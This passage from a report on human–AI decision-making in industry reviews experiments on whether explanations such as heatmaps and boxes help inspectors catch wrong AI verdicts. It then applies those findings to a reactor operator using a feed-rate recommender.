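A formaldehyde experiment on this plan could separate the effects of early information about a fault from those of advice on what to do about it, which the recommender in Turin and Dublin delivered together. Researchers could use the wrong recommendations to measure how often people follow bad advice, and whether those who had practised with it did so less. To test escalation as well, they could give half the participants a deadline and a fallback action, and have the supervisor sometimes fail to answer.

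## Factory experiments on whether explanations help

Letouzé and colleagues list lack of explainability among the reasons their imagined operator follows bad advice. If they are right, workers who can see the reason for an AI's advice should follow wrong advice less often. Researchers have tested this on factory inspection tasks, where a person looks at a product, reads an AI's verdict and decides whether to pass the product. Explanations helped a lot at a Siemens electronics factory. In a simulated chocolate factory, explanations made little difference when the AI was wrong, and bad explanations led people to reject correct verdicts.

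### Circuit boards at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The 48 workers in the analysis had almost 14 years' experience on average. Each had 35 minutes to judge the same 200 images of printed circuit boards, or about ten seconds per board, for a total of 9,600 assessments. Twenty-eight of the boards had defects, such as a missing or wrongly fitted component.

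The AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. All the workers saw the score and a picture of a defect-free board for comparison. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking areas the AI flagged as possibly defective.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
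|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that the worker rejected. It suits this task because most boards were good, so a worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The heatmaps did not slow workers down, as both groups took about five seconds a board.

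The last row of the table supports the claim about explanations, but it is based on very few cases. The AI's scores imply that it was wrong about five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and flagging three good boards. The percentages are consistent with 22 workers without heatmaps following a wrong prediction 15 times out of 110, and 26 workers with heatmaps doing so 4 times out of 130. The difference is statistically significant, but it all comes from the same five boards, so one or two unusual boards could have had a large influence.

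On average, a worker without heatmaps overruled about 13 of the AI's correct predictions and followed less than one wrong one. With heatmaps, a worker overruled about three correct predictions. Roughly 19 in 20 of the errors that the heatmaps prevented were rejections of correct advice. Workers without heatmaps made more mistakes than the AI would have made alone, mainly because they trusted it too little.

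Senoner and colleagues then gave 113 radiologists a similar task, finding lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. The paper reports no significance test for that difference, so it may be due to chance. Even so, it shows how an explanation could improve overall accuracy while making people slightly more likely to follow wrong advice, which a plant would miss if it measured only overall accuracy.

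Siemens funded one of the researchers, but Senoner and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and state that the funders had no control over the analysis.

### Chocolate moulds in Dresden

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments that deliberately varied the quality of the explanations, which the Siemens experiment did not do. Both took place at Dresden University of Technology, each with 30 participants. Participants first saw a message with the AI's verdict on the chocolate, "faulty" or "okay". They then saw a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any were faulty. Everyone did one round with the message alone and another in which a red box also marked the supposed fault.

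The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose its mistakes. The table gives the results of the second experiment, which used only fractures, the hardest kind of fault to see.

| What the AI did | Share of images | Human errors, verdict only | Human errors, verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a fault and boxed it | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a fault but boxed an intact bar | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
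| Missed a fault, so showed no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault in intact chocolate and boxed a bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Passed intact chocolate, so showed no box | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. The first experiment, which included easier faults, showed the same pattern. Correct boxes reduced errors from 19.3% to 5.0%, and misplaced boxes raised them from 17.2% to 27.4%.

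Across all the images in the second experiment, the boxes reduced errors from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average decision time from 3.4 seconds to 2.2.

The boxes did not significantly change how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, whether it had missed a fault or reported one in intact chocolate. When the AI missed a fault, it had nothing to mark, so this kind of explanation could not reveal the error. A recommender that fails to advise a feed cut has the same limitation, because there is no advice to explain. When the AI reported a fault in intact chocolate, most people recognised the mistake without a box, and having one only made them about a second faster.

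Misplaced boxes caused a different kind of error. The AI correctly classified the mould as faulty, but the box marked an intact bar. Participants looked at that bar, saw nothing wrong and often concluded that the whole mould was fine, although accepting the AI's verdict without checking would have given the right answer.

Eye tracking supports this account. When the box was misplaced, people searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of images with a misplaced box and 75% of images without a box. Individuals varied widely, but few skipped the search altogether. Müller and colleagues found little sign of over-reliance on the AI. Participants did check its explanation, but this check replaced a more thorough search.

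Correct boxes prevented about 31 human errors per 100 faults that the AI reported, and misplaced boxes caused about 25 per 100. If people kept behaving in the same way, the boxes would reduce errors on these faults as long as fewer than about 55% were misplaced. That is a generous limit for a chocolate factory, where an error spoils one mould. For a reactor, the average is a poor guide, because the harm from a single error could outweigh years of small improvements.

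### Why the results differ

The heatmaps in Zug probably marked the right place more often than the boxes in Dresden did. The Siemens AI was wrong about 2.5% of the boards. The simulated AI gave the wrong verdict on 20% of the moulds and a misplaced box on another 10%. When explanations are nearly always right, workers gain a lot by using them and are rarely misled.

The two tasks also differed in how easily people could check the AI's verdict. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that, for a single decision, an explanation is most useful when it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning matters less. The paper adds that some explanations take too much effort to verify.

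A person can confirm the verdict at a glance if the box surrounds a real fracture, but if it surrounds an intact bar, they learn only that the box is wrong. To check the verdict, they would then have to search up to 80 other bars in the few seconds left. The Siemens workers had twice as long and a faultless board to compare with. Misplaced boxes did less harm in the first chocolate experiment, where participants could also call up a picture of the intact mould. The picture may not have been the reason, though, because the faults were also easier.

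Experience seems to matter less than one might expect. When Senoner and colleagues gave the circuit-board task to people recruited online, heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, close to the factory workers' 7.7. The highly trained radiologists still followed about half of the AI's wrong predictions. Their AI misclassified five of the 50 X-rays, four times the error rate at Siemens, and a faint lesion is harder to confirm than a missing component.

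Participants in both experiments saw far more faults than they normally would. Two thirds of the chocolate moulds and 14% of the circuit boards were faulty. Inspectors who expect a fault will probably search harder than those who have seen hundreds of good products in a row.

### Reviews and newer experiments

The Siemens result is better than most. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of image highlighting and found that highlighting often had no effect or made people perform worse. When people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its answer, highlighting usually helped only if the AI was wrong, but when they had to judge the image, as inspectors do, it usually helped only if the AI was right. The radiologists fit this pattern, but the Siemens workers did not, because they also became better at catching wrong predictions.

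*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a broader meta-analysis of 27 articles, found that people with explained AI advice did better than people with no help. But explanations again added only a small gain over unexplained AI advice, in a comparison that covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it ranked the inputs, showed similar cases or described what would have changed the answer.

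All of these studies involved choosing among fixed options. Accepting or rejecting a recommendation is a choice of that kind, but picking a safe feed rate is not.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations for a task closer to that of an industrial recommender: Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to propose the next setting to try. Explanations improved people's performance and understanding, and the researchers found no evidence of over-reliance. This is encouraging for optimisers that adjust a process in small, reversible steps, because the user normally sees the result of each trial before the next suggestion. The reactor's operator, however, sees no result until after the feed has gone up.

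Showing how confident the AI is may help more than a written explanation. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which displaying the AI's confidence significantly improved people's judgement of when to rely on it, but text explanations did not. Displaying confidence could still mislead the operator of the invented reactor. If the recommender's training data included no stuck valves, it could show high confidence in 5.0 m³/h when the valve was stuck, which would reassure the operator when they most needed to doubt the recommendation.

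Explanations can also persuade people just by being present. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites research in which people took explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of judging their content. When the AI was wrong, people in that research did best with the displays they liked and trusted least. The critique recommends making users do some checking of their own, for instance by asking them why the recommendation might be wrong. This would take time, so a plant might want to reserve it for recommendations with a small safety margin.

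*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) gives an example of text that could persuade in this way. The researchers paired a circuit-board heatmap with an explanation written by a language model. Part of the explanation told the reader to check the marked area for a missing or misaligned component, which an inspector can do. Another part stated that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, the Siemens result. That figure may well increase trust without giving the inspector any information about the board on the screen.

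The study measured how well people felt they understood the AI and how much they trusted it. Neither measure shows whether they would catch a mistake. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to measure performance and recovery from errors as well. It also finds that the effect of AI support depends on the task, so a plant should be cautious about relying on another plant's results.

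Many explanations are of little use on a factory floor, even when they are accurate. According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of human-centred manufacturing, the standard methods rank the inputs behind a prediction, which data scientists can interpret but operators can rarely act on. In one of its examples, a system that monitors workers' fatigue identifies the movement of a chest sensor and the maximum heart rate as the main predictors, but a supervisor can't tell from this whether to give the worker a break.

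### From circuit boards to a reactor

An inspector can compare a heatmap with the board, but the reactor's operator can compare an explanation only with instrument readings. The inspector would have the same difficulty if the screen showed the board's design drawing instead of a photograph. If a connector were missing, the heatmap would mark its location, but the drawing would show the connector in place and the inspector would pass the board. The commanded valve position misleads the operator in the same way, because it shows only where the valve should be. Improving the heatmap would not help the inspector without a photograph of the board.

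The timing also differs. A circuit board's defect is already there when the inspector looks, and a glance takes seconds. Before UCA-1, the reactor's temperature is still normal, and the operator's cooling test takes several minutes, so a busy operator would be tempted to skip it. Earlier studies that Müller and colleagues cite found that people check automated advice less when they are under time pressure or have several tasks.

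Inspectors also get more practice with errors than operators do. A Siemens worker saw about five wrong predictions in half an hour, while an operator might work for years before a cooling valve sticks. In the control-room research, people who had seen an aid fail were more watchful, so explanations would probably help less with a rare fault than they appeared to in the factory experiments.

The harm from misplaced boxes could occur at a reactor more readily than the benefit of the heatmaps. For example, the cooling might weaken and the recommender might correctly advise a lower feed rate but wrongly identify a faulty feed meter as the cause. The operator might then check the meter, find that it works, and reject the advice while the reactor's contents keep warming. Such a mistake is realistic, since the recommender on the simulated formaldehyde plant briefly identified the wrong component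 as the cause of a real fault.

Designers could reduce this risk by showing the evidence of danger separately from the suspected cause. The message might read "contents 2 K above forecast; possible cause: feed meter". An operator who ruled out the meter would still see that the temperature was too high and must have another cause.
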